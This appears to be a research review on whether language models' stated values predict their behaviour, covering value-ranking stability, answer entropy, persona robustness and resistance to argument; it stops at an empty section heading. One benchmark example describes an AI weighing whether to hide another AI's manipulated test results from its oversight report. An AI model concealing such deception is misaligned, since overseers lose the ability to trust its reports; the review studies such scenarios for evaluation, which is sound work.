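A model's answer to a question about values depends partly on its values and partly on incidental details, such as which option comes first. These details should make no difference if the model strongly favours honesty, but they may determine the answer if its preference is weak. Moving from a questionnaire to a concrete task changes much more than the order of the options, so the preferences that stay the same under small changes of wording should be the most likely to carry over. This is the argument for measuring the strength of a value by the stability of the model's answers, and it fits the evidence that stable attitudes predicted people's behaviour better than unstable ones.

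*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports the first step of the argument. Seven models chose between two options, then chose again with the positions swapped. In 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better, no model chose the same position both times. As the options came closer in value, position decided more of the choices. The choices were economic, not moral, but they suggest that sensitivity to layout is a rough measure of how weak a preference is.

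The second step, from stable answers to action, is harder to test because researchers need to compare the ranking of values a model states with the ranking its behavior shows.

### How LitmusValues builds and compares rankings

LitmusValues, the framework in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, produces both rankings for 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. The values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. The stated ranking is based on 1,200 questions that compare values in the abstract, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings.

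The enacted ranking comes from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 stories in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results. Exposing the deception would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients, so the first AI must decide whether to hide it in its oversight report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and gave an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions.

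A simple way to rank values is by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model sides with a value. This works for the abstract questions, where every value meets every other equally often. In the dilemmas, some values face tougher opponents than others, so the framework uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. In the standard version, when value A meets value B, the expected score for A is

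E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings. After the choice, A's rating changes by K·(S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is a fixed step. A win over an equal opponent therefore earns half of K, while a win over an opponent rated 400 points lower earns only about a eleventh of it. Sorting the final ratings gives ranks from 1 to 16.

Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings agree:

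ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With 16 values, a single large mismatch lowers ρ considerably. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked and 1st in the dilemmas, and that 13-place difference alone lowers ρ by about 0.25.

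Overall, ρ was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their statements were no guide to their choices. Whether those statements were firm depends on the test. Adding a definition of each value to the questions barely changed the stated rankings, which correlated at 0.976 and 0.991 with the originals. But agreement among the five wordings was only 0.629 for GPT-4o and 0.550 for Claude, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The enacted rankings agreed better across five kinds of setting (0.692 and 0.762).

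The enacted ranking does seem to predict some behavior outside the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher in AIRiskDilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench, a test of whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime (ρ = 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (ρ = −0.48). So the stated ranking may be the weaker measure, because it mixes firm preferences with arbitrary ones.

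### Letting models decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues added two options to the abstract questions to keep out arbitrary answers, one for weighting the values equally and one for "it depends". They dropped these neutral answers and ranked the values by their win rate in the remaining answers. They set the temperature to zero, so the rankings do not reflect random sampling.

With the new options available, the models gave neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of their replies, depending on the model. When neutral answers were excluded, the stated rankings of many models matched their forced choices in the dilemmas much better. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

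The best evidence for the case is that when a model takes a side although it could have abstained, that side appears to help predict its later choices. Many of the mismatches between stated values and behavior in earlier studies may therefore come from preferences the models barely held.

Besides removing weak preferences, the filter changes which comparisons count towards each value's rank. Suppose a model takes a side on privacy only against creativity, adaptability and learning, and picks privacy every time, for a win rate of 100 per cent. If it also takes a side on truthfulness against fourteen other values and picks truthfulness in 112 of 140 questions, the win rate for truthfulness is 80 per cent. Privacy then ranks higher, although the model never chose between the two and privacy was compared only with weak competitors. This distortion probably does not explain the whole gain, because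 there is no obvious reason why it should bring the stated ranking closer to the enacted one. But the filtered and unfiltered stated rankings still differ in more than the removal of noise.

The wording may have changed too. The original questions ask, for example, which value the model leans toward when making ethical decisions. The new ones ask what should take priority when two values conflict, as they do in a dilemma. In people, a better match between question and act raised the attitude–behaviour correlation more than certainty or accessibility did. If the baseline kept the original wording, some of the improvement may come from the better questions.

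A third difficulty is that a neutral answer can mean different things. "It depends" may come from a model with no preference, or from one that has strong preferences on both sides and needs the facts of the case to decide. The second model resembles an ambivalent person, for whom greater certainty can make change easier. Dropping both kinds of answer leaves only lopsided preferences, which are extreme as well as firm. The formula in the previous section requires separate measures of extremity and strength, but this filter selects for both at once.

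When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. Some variants of Mistral 3 8B gave a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal in about 70 per cent. If models act on the values they state firmly, the correlation should have risen further, because removing neutral answers from both the statements and the choices leaves only firm ones.

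A defender can reply that too few choices were left to rate the values reliably. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models only if their neutrality rate exceeded 99 per cent, and a model at that threshold would have taken a side in 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. Ratings of 16 values from so few choices would be mostly noise. This reply is reasonable for the most neutral models. But a deployed AI system can often ask its user or decline to act, so a dilemma that permits abstention may be closer to deployment than one that forbids it. The stated ranking has not yet been shown to predict anything when models can abstain.

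The link with capability doesn't settle whether firmly stated values guide what models do, either. Mahajan and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The linear correlation is .42, which is weaker than the rank correlation and not statistically significant (p = .11). Capability is also not the same as firmness, so it would be more direct to test whether models that take sides more consistently make choices that better match their stated values.

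Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, told it to follow the ranking strictly whenever values conflicted, and gave it the dilemmas again. This should have helped if the models held those priorities and merely failed to apply them. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B improved modestly, but many other models got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. Earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite found that such prompts improved alignment by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six.

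I would not read much into this failure. The model has to work out which of 16 values each action serves, while the scoring relies on labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model could follow its ranking faithfully and still score as inconsistent because it read the dilemma differently from Claude. Being told to obey a ranking also differs from holding the values in it. The result does show that instructing a model to follow a stated ranking is not enough to make its choices match that ranking.

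### Stability after an unrelated conversation

Abstaining is an indirect sign of a weak attitude. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) measured stability directly, by testing whether a model's value scores changed after a conversation about something else. The study covered 21 models from six families. Each model first chatted with a copy of itself playing a human user. The topic was a joke, a poem, a chess game, the Battle of Hastings or a point of grammar. The model then completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In some runs it played itself, and in others it played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people.

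Kovač and colleagues took two kinds of stability from research on human development. Rank-order stability is how well the individuals in a group keep their order on one value across contexts, such as whether Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than Gollum both after a chat about chess and after a chat about poetry. Researchers calculate it by correlating the order of the individuals in the two contexts. Ipsative stability is how well one individual's values keep their order, such as whether Gandalf puts benevolence above power in both conversations. Researchers calculate it by correlating the order of that individual's values in the two contexts.

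For models without a persona, ipsative stability was highest in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (0.84) and Qwen 72B (0.73), and low in several Llama 2 and Phi models. Two studies of people found stability of 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues note that this comparison favors the models, because the people had lived through years of change and the models had only discussed chess.

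The evidence linking stated values to behaviour comes from a donation task. While playing a Tolkien character, the model decided how many of ten coins to give to a beggar, who might be an elf, a dwarf, an orc, a human or a hobbit. In models whose values were more stable from one conversation to the next, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and characters who scored higher on power and achievement gave less, as the theory behind the questionnaire predicts. The pattern was weaker in the less stable families, Llama 2 and Phi.

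The correlations were small, though. The largest, for benevolence in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, was below 0.3, so a character's stated benevolence accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how characters ranked on giving. Noise in the scores weakens correlations, so the real link may be stronger, but noise could also explain some of the difference between stable and unstable models.

The comparison is also between models, so something other than firmness may explain the pattern. A model that keeps track of its instructions well will give steadier questionnaire answers in character and will also act more in character when a beggar appears. Skill at role-play could produce the whole pattern even if no value in any model were stronger than another. The stated values also belonged to characters, and the stability of the models' own value rankings was not compared with their own donations.

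When Kovač and colleagues extended the chats for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in its Tolkien roles, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Ipsative stability stayed about the same, with personas and without. They confirmed that rank-order stability fell because the characters drifted towards a similar set of values. After a long chat, Gandalf and Gollum no longer differed reliably, although each still had a consistent order of priorities. For a company that gives a model a persona, a steady ranking is therefore poor evidence that the model has kept its assigned values.

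### Tests within a single model

The closest test I know of within a single model is *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). It gave 35 configurations of open models 5,144 situations, including the 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas. Each model first rated every possible action separately on a six-step scale, and later chose between the same actions, presented in both orders.

The score for a pair was 1 if the model chose the action it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if it had rated them the same. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers. All of them scored above chance in each of the four sets of situations, and ten configurations passed every statistical check. The median score was 0.228 above chance, or about 73 per cent. For AIRiskDilemmas alone, it was 0.237 above chance.

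So what a model says about an action does carry over to its choice, within one model and on many of the same dilemmas where whole-value rankings had disagreed. This helps the case for stated values in general, but it is weaker evidence about firmness, because the score counts narrow and wide differences in ratings the same and ties pull it towards chance. Sorting the pairs by the size of the rating gap would show whether models follow clear preferences more consistently than slight ones, but Chetvergov and colleagues did not report that analysis. They also took one answer per question at zero temperature, so the data offer no separate measure of stability.

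Two other recent studies found that models' responses were stable but that their stated values predicted behaviour poorly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned personality questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user wants advice, and collected 20 free-form replies per situation from each of 25 models. Even where ten human annotators split evenly, a model's replies recommended the same action more than 91 per cent of the time on average. Yet the models' self-reports were poor predictors of that advice. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive course. The study showed stability in the advice, not in the self-reports, so it doesn't show whether firmer self-reports would have predicted the advice better.

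Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised on moral dilemmas. The test answers were acceptably stable under rewording, but the scores did not match behaviour, and for sexism and racism they sometimes correlated negatively with it. A model could reliably reject sexist statements and still write more stereotyped letters than a model that rejected fewer.

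This is serious evidence against the simple claim that stable answers are enough to predict behavior. It does not rule out a moderator effect, because Jung and colleagues compared models without testing whether answers predicted behavior better in the more stable ones. Chetvergov and colleagues probably got different results because their ratings and choices concerned the same action in the same situation. By contrast, agreeing that "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men" is only distantly related to choosing adjectives in a letter for a student named Kelly. A firm answer to a loosely related question may be no better a guide to behavior than an unstable one.

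Rewording may also be too gentle a test to separate firm values from weak ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five current model families gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten scenarios. The estimates are rough with so few scenarios, but if nearly all verdicts survive a paraphrase, the test does little to identify the strong ones.

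Changing the format is a harsher test. Jung and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply when they reversed the answer options, especially in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also found that measured values depended partly on which of five prompt templates it used. If position and labels matter most where preferences are weak, as the economic experiments suggest, these changes measure firmness better.

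*Right vs. Right* (2024) has already filtered enacted values for stability. It kept only the scenarios in which a model gave the same answer under all four prompts, and dropped models that did so in fewer than 47.4 per cent of scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, models preferred truth to loyalty 93.48 per cent of the time, but mercy to justice only 68.49 per cent. Applying the same filter to stated values would test the argument more fairly than neutral options do, because it would measure stability separately from the direction of the answer. Mahajan and colleagues pooled their five wordings into one ranking, so their results can't show whether the values that came out the same in all five were the ones that guided choices.

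Pooling can also hide instability. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices may come from several coherent orderings that apply on different occasions. A model that puts privacy first in 70 per cent of conversations and safety first in the rest would have a stable average ranking, but a user could encounter either ordering.

Even an answer that never changes may have little to do with the value in question. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models write examples that complied with or violated a principle, then judge those examples in a fresh conversation. Qwen3-14B's judgments matched the intended label 93.49 per cent of the time, but only 9.23 per cent of its examples were violations. When compliant and violating cases counted equally, agreement fell to 67.55 per cent. Much of the model's apparent consistency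 came from the rarity of the cases it handled badly. Across 24 models, average stated confidence was almost unrelated to consistency (r = .064). Answer entropy, which uses the spread of a model's probabilities, does not rely on such reports.

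## The case that probabilities reveal how certain a model is of its values

When a person says that privacy matters more than convenience, a listener doesn't learn how close the person came to giving a different answer. With a language model, researchers can often see this in the token probabilities. If one model gives "privacy" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, both will usually answer "privacy", but the first seems more certain. On this view, researchers can use probabilities to measure a model's certainty without asking it how sure it is.

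There is also a reason to expect this kind of certainty to carry over to action. At a temperature of 1, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. If there are only two answers, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of about 2.9, and 0.55 to a gap of 0.2. If a new context lowers the score of "privacy" by 1 relative to the other answer, a model that started at 0.95 still gives "privacy" a probability of 0.87, while one that started at 0.55 falls to 0.31 and now favors the other answer. The argument assumes that a new context moves firm and weak preferences by similar amounts, which may be false.

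*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives this idea a basis in economics. When a language model must choose in a single token, it follows the same rule as the conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people choose, so the scores it gives the answers can serve as a scale of preference. The paper applies this only to the preferences a model has before it reasons, and leaves open whether long deliberation would change them.

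### From probabilities to entropy

Researchers get a probability for each answer in one of three ways. If the model answers with a label such as "A", they can read the probability of that token. They can also score the full text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its average probability per token. If the company that runs the model hides its probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

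The methods can disagree. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews work showing that the option with the most probable label is often not the one the model picks when it writes out its answer, especially if the model is poor at following instructions. Counting answers can also mislead, because a small sample can miss the less likely answer and make the model look completely certain when it is not. At a temperature of 0.7, an option with a probability of 10 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five tries.

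Answer entropy turns the probabilities into one number for how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(i)·ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of answer i, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With two answers, H is 0 when one has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when each has half. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report H in bits, so this maximum is 1.

Entropy also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example of two answers with scores of 2 and 0, it is 0.09 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.58 at 2. Comparing two models' entropies is therefore meaningless unless the temperature is the same, and even then the models' scores may be on different scales.

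### One moral question in six wordings

Most later work builds on the method that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote or generated 1,367 short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as when a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or hit them. The other 680 were hard cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

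They put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three question templates and both orders of the actions. At a temperature of 1, they sampled five answers per form for the easy scenarios and ten for the hard ones, and used rules to match each answer to an action. They then calculated three quantities:

- The average entropy per wording is the mean of the six separate entropies. It is low if the model is sure of its answer each time.
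- The marginal entropy is the entropy after averaging the six sets of probabilities. It is low only if the model is sure of the same answer each time.
- Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between each wording's probabilities and the overall average. It is 1 if wording makes no difference.

The three are linked by an identity:

marginal entropy = average entropy per wording + (1 − consistency)

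A high marginal entropy can thus come from real indecision, sensitivity to wording, or both. The table compares two invented models on one question, with three wordings instead of six for simplicity.

| | Probability of A under three wordings | Average entropy per wording | Averaged probability of A | Marginal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Model 2 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

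Both models have a marginal entropy close to the maximum of 0.69. Model 2 leans slightly towards A whatever the wording. Model 1 is nearly certain every time, but the second wording reverses its answer. This disagreement between wordings accounts for 0.45 of Model 1's marginal entropy of 0.65. A researcher who used only one wording would conclude that Model 1 had a firm view.

Many real models behave like Model 1. Scherrer and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were certain under each wording, but many of these changed their answers between wordings. Three small OpenAI models seemed unsure even in easy scenarios, mainly because their answers changed with the order of the options and the question template. Small models from Google and the BigScience project also seemed unsure, but they were consistently unsure, like Model 2.

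Most models were uncertain in the hard scenarios, as one would hope. Seven, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, showed a clear preference. Their average marginal entropy was 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues equate with a split of about 80 to 20, so the figure must be in bits. GPT-4, the Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least .75 between any two of them. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models views that carried over to ambiguous cases.

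The way refusals are scored makes the measure weaker for the firmest values. If a model gave no valid answer to one wording of a question, Scherrer and colleagues set the probability of each action to 0.5. A model that always refused to choose whom to kill would therefore be scored as completely undecided, although its refusal might be its most dependable behaviour. They reduced the problem by telling models not to refuse, but this also suppresses a sign that a value is strongly held.

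All 28 models are now old, but *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found the same sensitivity in eight newer ones, even at a temperature of zero. Each dilemma came in five versions, and in 31 to 43 per cent of these sets, depending on the model, the answers were not all the same. At least three of the five answers always agreed, but this must happen when a question has two options, even if the model chooses at random, so it is not evidence of the stable majority preferences the paper reports. A better sign of real preferences is that the models were most consistent when the two values were far apart, such as hedonism and universalism, and least consistent when they were close.

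### Certain in every role, but of different things

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, made a similar separation using personas instead of wordings. Fifteen models each played 100 characters, and as each character they answered each of the 30 questions in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times, at a temperature of 0.1. The questionnaire asks for ratings from 0 to 5 on matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

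Moral robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings. Moral susceptibility is how much the average ratings differ between characters. A model with high robustness and high susceptibility gives one consistent answer when it plays a nun and a different consistent answer when it plays a gangster.

Robustness was 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose repeated ratings differed by about a hundredth of a point, and about 3.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3, whose ratings differed by about a third of a point. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. The two measures were uncorrelated across the 15 models (r = −.03), so how steadily a model answers in one role barely predicts how much a new role will change its answers.

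But as with the Tolkien characters, skill at role-play may explain the changes, so susceptibility is weak evidence about the values a model has when it has no assigned role.

Robustness also depends on the temperature, and it rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero. At 0.1, a score gap of only 0.5 between two ratings gives the leading one a probability of more than 99 per cent. Costa and colleagues calculated robustness from token probabilities for five OpenAI models over a range of temperatures and found that their ranking did not change. Repeated sampling gave similar results. This supports the ranking of these five, but the large lead of the Claude models was measured only from samples at 0.1.

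A model may also give a low rating consistently. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.00 on harm and care, with a standard error of zero, while the average across all the models was 4.11. Robustness measures how reliably a model repeats a rating, not how much the model cares about harm.

### Confidence in words and in probabilities

If a model's probabilities are hidden, researchers can instead ask it how sure it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether such reports match the probabilities in 30 open models on ten tasks, such as judging grammar and answering general knowledge questions. In the eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The average correlation across questions between this score and the probability of the answer was .135.

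They also averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt. The averages were weakly correlated (r = .26) among base models, which have had no training as assistants, and uncorrelated (r = −.005) among instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies offer as chatbots. The tuned models' probabilities were often close to 1 and their reported confidence was usually high, so neither measure varied enough for the two to correlate.

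The way a question is asked also affects how certain a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of them when it answered in words and in 80 per cent when it answered with a number. In the numerical answers, most of the token probability was also on the number for "certain". Token probabilities can therefore mislead as well, since the probability of a confidence rating measures how likely the model is to give that rating rather than how certain it is.

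For facts, there is some evidence that probabilities are more informative than the confidence a model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the entropy of the token scores separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. It attributes the weakness of stated confidence to how models put confidence into words, because the information seems to be present inside the network. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that also found stated confidence less reliable. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies disagree about which is better, and that the result can depend on how researchers make the comparison.

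*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the best reason not to dismiss a model's stated certainty. It inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tested how well that belief predicted the model's other responses. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted those responses more than 90 per cent as well as the inferred belief did. Stated probabilities did much worse in weak models, whose beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions. A capable model's report about its values may therefore be more useful than the small correlations in older models suggest.

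All these studies concern facts or events, where researchers can check confidence against the truth. When a model is 90 per cent sure, it should be right nine times out of ten. Researchers can't check confidence this way for the claim that loyalty matters more than fairness. The only comparable test for values is whether a model's confidence predicts what it does, including whether it keeps its position when someone argues against it.

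### What else makes a model look certain

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin in *Certain but not Probable?*. Both models answered "heads" all ten times, with a probability of almost 1, and asking for a fair coin made hardly any difference. By the entropy measure, they were as certain of "heads" as a model could be of any moral principle. It makes no sense to call this a conviction, so something other than a value can evidently concentrate the probability on one answer.

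Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is a likely cause. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared models' free-text answers to survey questions before and after post-training. The similarity between answers, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, rose from 0.076 to 0.368 for Qwen3-14B and roughly tripled for two Olmo models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety through successive versions of Olmo 3 and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data.

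*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same on opinion questions. A model answered each of 20 survey items in the role of five different people, 50 times per role. In 57 of the 100 combinations of item and role, it gave the same answer all 50 times, and the average entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9 per cent of the maximum. When told to give one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the model gave the first in all 200 attempts.

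Developers also use post-training to instil values, so some of the certainty it creates should be real. Costa and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and they attribute this to post-training. But the same pattern would appear if some companies' methods made every answer more uniform, including choices between heads and tails. Comparing a model's entropy on questions of value with its entropy on arbitrary choices could separate the two explanations. If entropy is no lower on the value questions, a low figure there is not evidence of a firm value.

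How certain a model seems can also depend on whose words it is predicting. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy in five instruction-tuned models and found it low mainly when the model was writing as the assistant or processing its own text. Entropy was significantly higher in the user's turns.

A model may also answer differently after reasoning than it does immediately. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models a choice between an honest and a deceptive option, for instance whether to correct a manager who praises them for a teammate's work. It measured the probability of each option either immediately or after up to 64 sentences of reasoning, and reports that reasoning increases honesty. If so, probabilities measured immediately can give a wrong picture of a model that reasons before it acts, as many current systems do.

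Option labels and order also distort the probabilities. *GYROval* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour particular labels more than particular positions, including a preference for "A" that persisted across 43 models when researchers randomised the order of the options. Suppose a model has no view on a question and gives whatever is labelled "A" a probability of 0.95. Each ordering then has an entropy of 0.20, as if the model were sure. Averaging the probabilities over both orderings gives each option 0.5, with the maximum entropy of 0.69. Swapping the labels is therefore essential, and when probabilities are hidden it is the only remedy *GYROval* considers workable.

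Passing that test is not enough, though. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-4o-mini's choices between places were 97 per cent consistent when the options swapped positions, but the paper itself finds that the context in which a company deploys a model changes the model's preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models expressed indecision far less often than people did when faced with hard choices about who should receive a transplant. In people, indecision can reflect a conflict between values, so a model that never hesitates may have a firm priority or may have missed the conflict.

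### Whether the probabilities predict action

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared the three ways of reading a probability and tested whether any predicted how models judge actions. They asked open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and varied the prompt style, the option order and the labels.

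Every method gave different results when these details changed, though the results changed less for larger models. Scoring the full text of each option was the most stable method on average. Small technical choices had large effects. For example, some models put more probability on "A" with a space before it than on "A" without one, and reading the probability of the wrong version could change more than half of the answers.

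Shen, Singh and colleagues point out that stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method, because a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing. So they also tested whether the probabilities were related to how the models rated actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote ten everyday scenarios for each survey question, with one action for each of two opposing answers. For a question about the importance of family, a character's spouse might propose that her elderly parents move in, and the character might agree or suggest a care home. Each model rated every action separately, and Shen, Singh and colleagues correlated its ratings with the probabilities it had given to the matching survey answers.

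The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the probabilities usually accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The highest correlations, about 0.4, came from counting the written answers of two Qwen models. For some smaller models the correlation was negative or indistinguishable from zero. These results weaken the case, especially because the test was generous, since rating an action is closer to answering a survey question than to acting.

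But the correlation is not a direct test of strength, because it cannot separate the direction of an answer from its firmness. A probability of 0.9 for "family is very important" reflects both. To test whether certainty matters, one would have to compare answers that point the same way and check whether those with lower entropy predict the ratings better. Shen, Singh and colleagues also averaged the probabilities over all the prompt styles and option orders before correlating them. This reduces noise, but it also makes Model 1 and Model 2 in the table above look the same.

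A more elaborate approach fits a preference scale to many choices at once. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives each outcome a utility with a mean μ, for how much the model prefers it, and a variance σ², for how much that preference fluctuates. If the fluctuations are independent, the probability that the model chooses outcome A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses A 92 per cent of the time. If both are 2, it does so only 64 per cent of the time. The variance is thus a candidate for strength that is separate from direction, and the paper found that choices become more coherent as models grow.

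The method treats inconsistency as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this assumption and found that, in every combination of model and dataset, models made circular choices (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) more often than noise alone could explain. A large variance may therefore reflect several firm rankings.

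Zhou and Ackerman fitted this kind of scale, then tested whether preferred outcomes made models work harder, and found that they did not. In another of their tests, models did worse when success would fund a harmful cause, of a kind that developers had probably trained them to reject. That work won only 40.5 per cent of blind comparisons against work for a competition with no cause attached. Perhaps only the values that training has most strongly reinforced affect how well a model works. However, harmful text in the prompt may disrupt the writing in some other way, and this test did not use each model's own preference scale.

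Research on factual questions offers a better design. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence in the chosen answer, then used that confidence to predict whether they abstained when later given the option. Because confidence was recorded first, the option to abstain could not influence it. A similar study of values could measure the entropy of a model's answers about privacy across many wordings, then test whether low entropy predicts that the model will protect a user's data in a later task where doing so makes the work harder.

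## The case that a strong value withstands argument

A model can answer with near certainty that privacy matters more than convenience and still change its answer as soon as a user gives a reason against it. Resistance is how well a model keeps to a stated position when someone argues against it within a conversation. To measure it, a researcher asks the model for a position, argues against it, asks again, and records whether and how much the answer changed.

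Resistance to argument probably matters for behaviour because models often meet reasons to set a value aside in the middle of a task. For example, an assistant that has said it values privacy may later read an email explaining why a customer's file must go to another company by noon. If the model gives up its position whenever it meets a plausible reason, its earlier statement is a poor guide to what it will do with the file. In Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis, confident people acted on their attitudes mainly because they still held them when the time came to act. A resistance test similarly checks whether a model still holds its stated value after hearing reasons to drop it.

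### Trust elasticity

Counting changed answers treats a model that gives way to a rumour the same as one that gives way to a clinical trial. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, adjust for this with a measure called trust elasticity, modelled on price elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to a change in price. The model first rates its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale. It then reads a counter-claim with a source and some evidence attached, and rates the original claim again. The formula is

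TE = d·(s1 − s0) / (a·e)

s0 and s1 are the ratings before and after the challenge, and d is +1 or −1, chosen so that movement towards the counter-claim is positive. The authority of the source, a, runs from 1 for an anonymous Reddit user to 4 for the World Health Organization. The quality of the evidence, e, runs from 1 for a small pilot study to 4 for a large randomised trial.

Suppose a model rates a claim at 2 and moves to 5 after the challenge. TE is 3/1 = 3 if the anonymous user's pilot study caused the shift, and 3/16, or about 0.19, if the World Health Organization's trial caused it. A negative TE means the model moved further from the counter-claim, and zero means it did not move.

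Averaging over all 16 combinations of source and evidence distinguishes gullible models from careful ones. A model that shifts by three points in every combination scores 0.81, while one that shifts by three points only when source and evidence are both at level 3 or above scores 0.06.

Qi and Lerman tested four models on 12 health claims. Four claims were plainly false, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but allowed no exceptions. All four models moved least on the false claims, with averages from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qi and Lerman describe these scores as near zero, though Llama's is higher than Qwen's average for either of the other groups. Llama moved most on the claims that allowed no exceptions, at 0.73. Qi and Lerman suggest that such claims leave room for a moderate position when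 someone objects. A model might likewise shift from "honesty always comes first" to "honesty usually comes first" without valuing honesty much less.

Each model also wrote the counter-claims used against it, so differences between models partly reflect how well they argue. Elasticity was only weakly linked to uncertainty. In Qwen, it correlated with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by its token probabilities (r = .18). In Llama, it correlated with the change in answer entropy under challenge (r = .19). Each measure accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in elasticity, and neither correlated with it in both models. The change in entropy also can't predict resistance, because it can be measured only after the model has seen the argument.

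### What the first answer reveals

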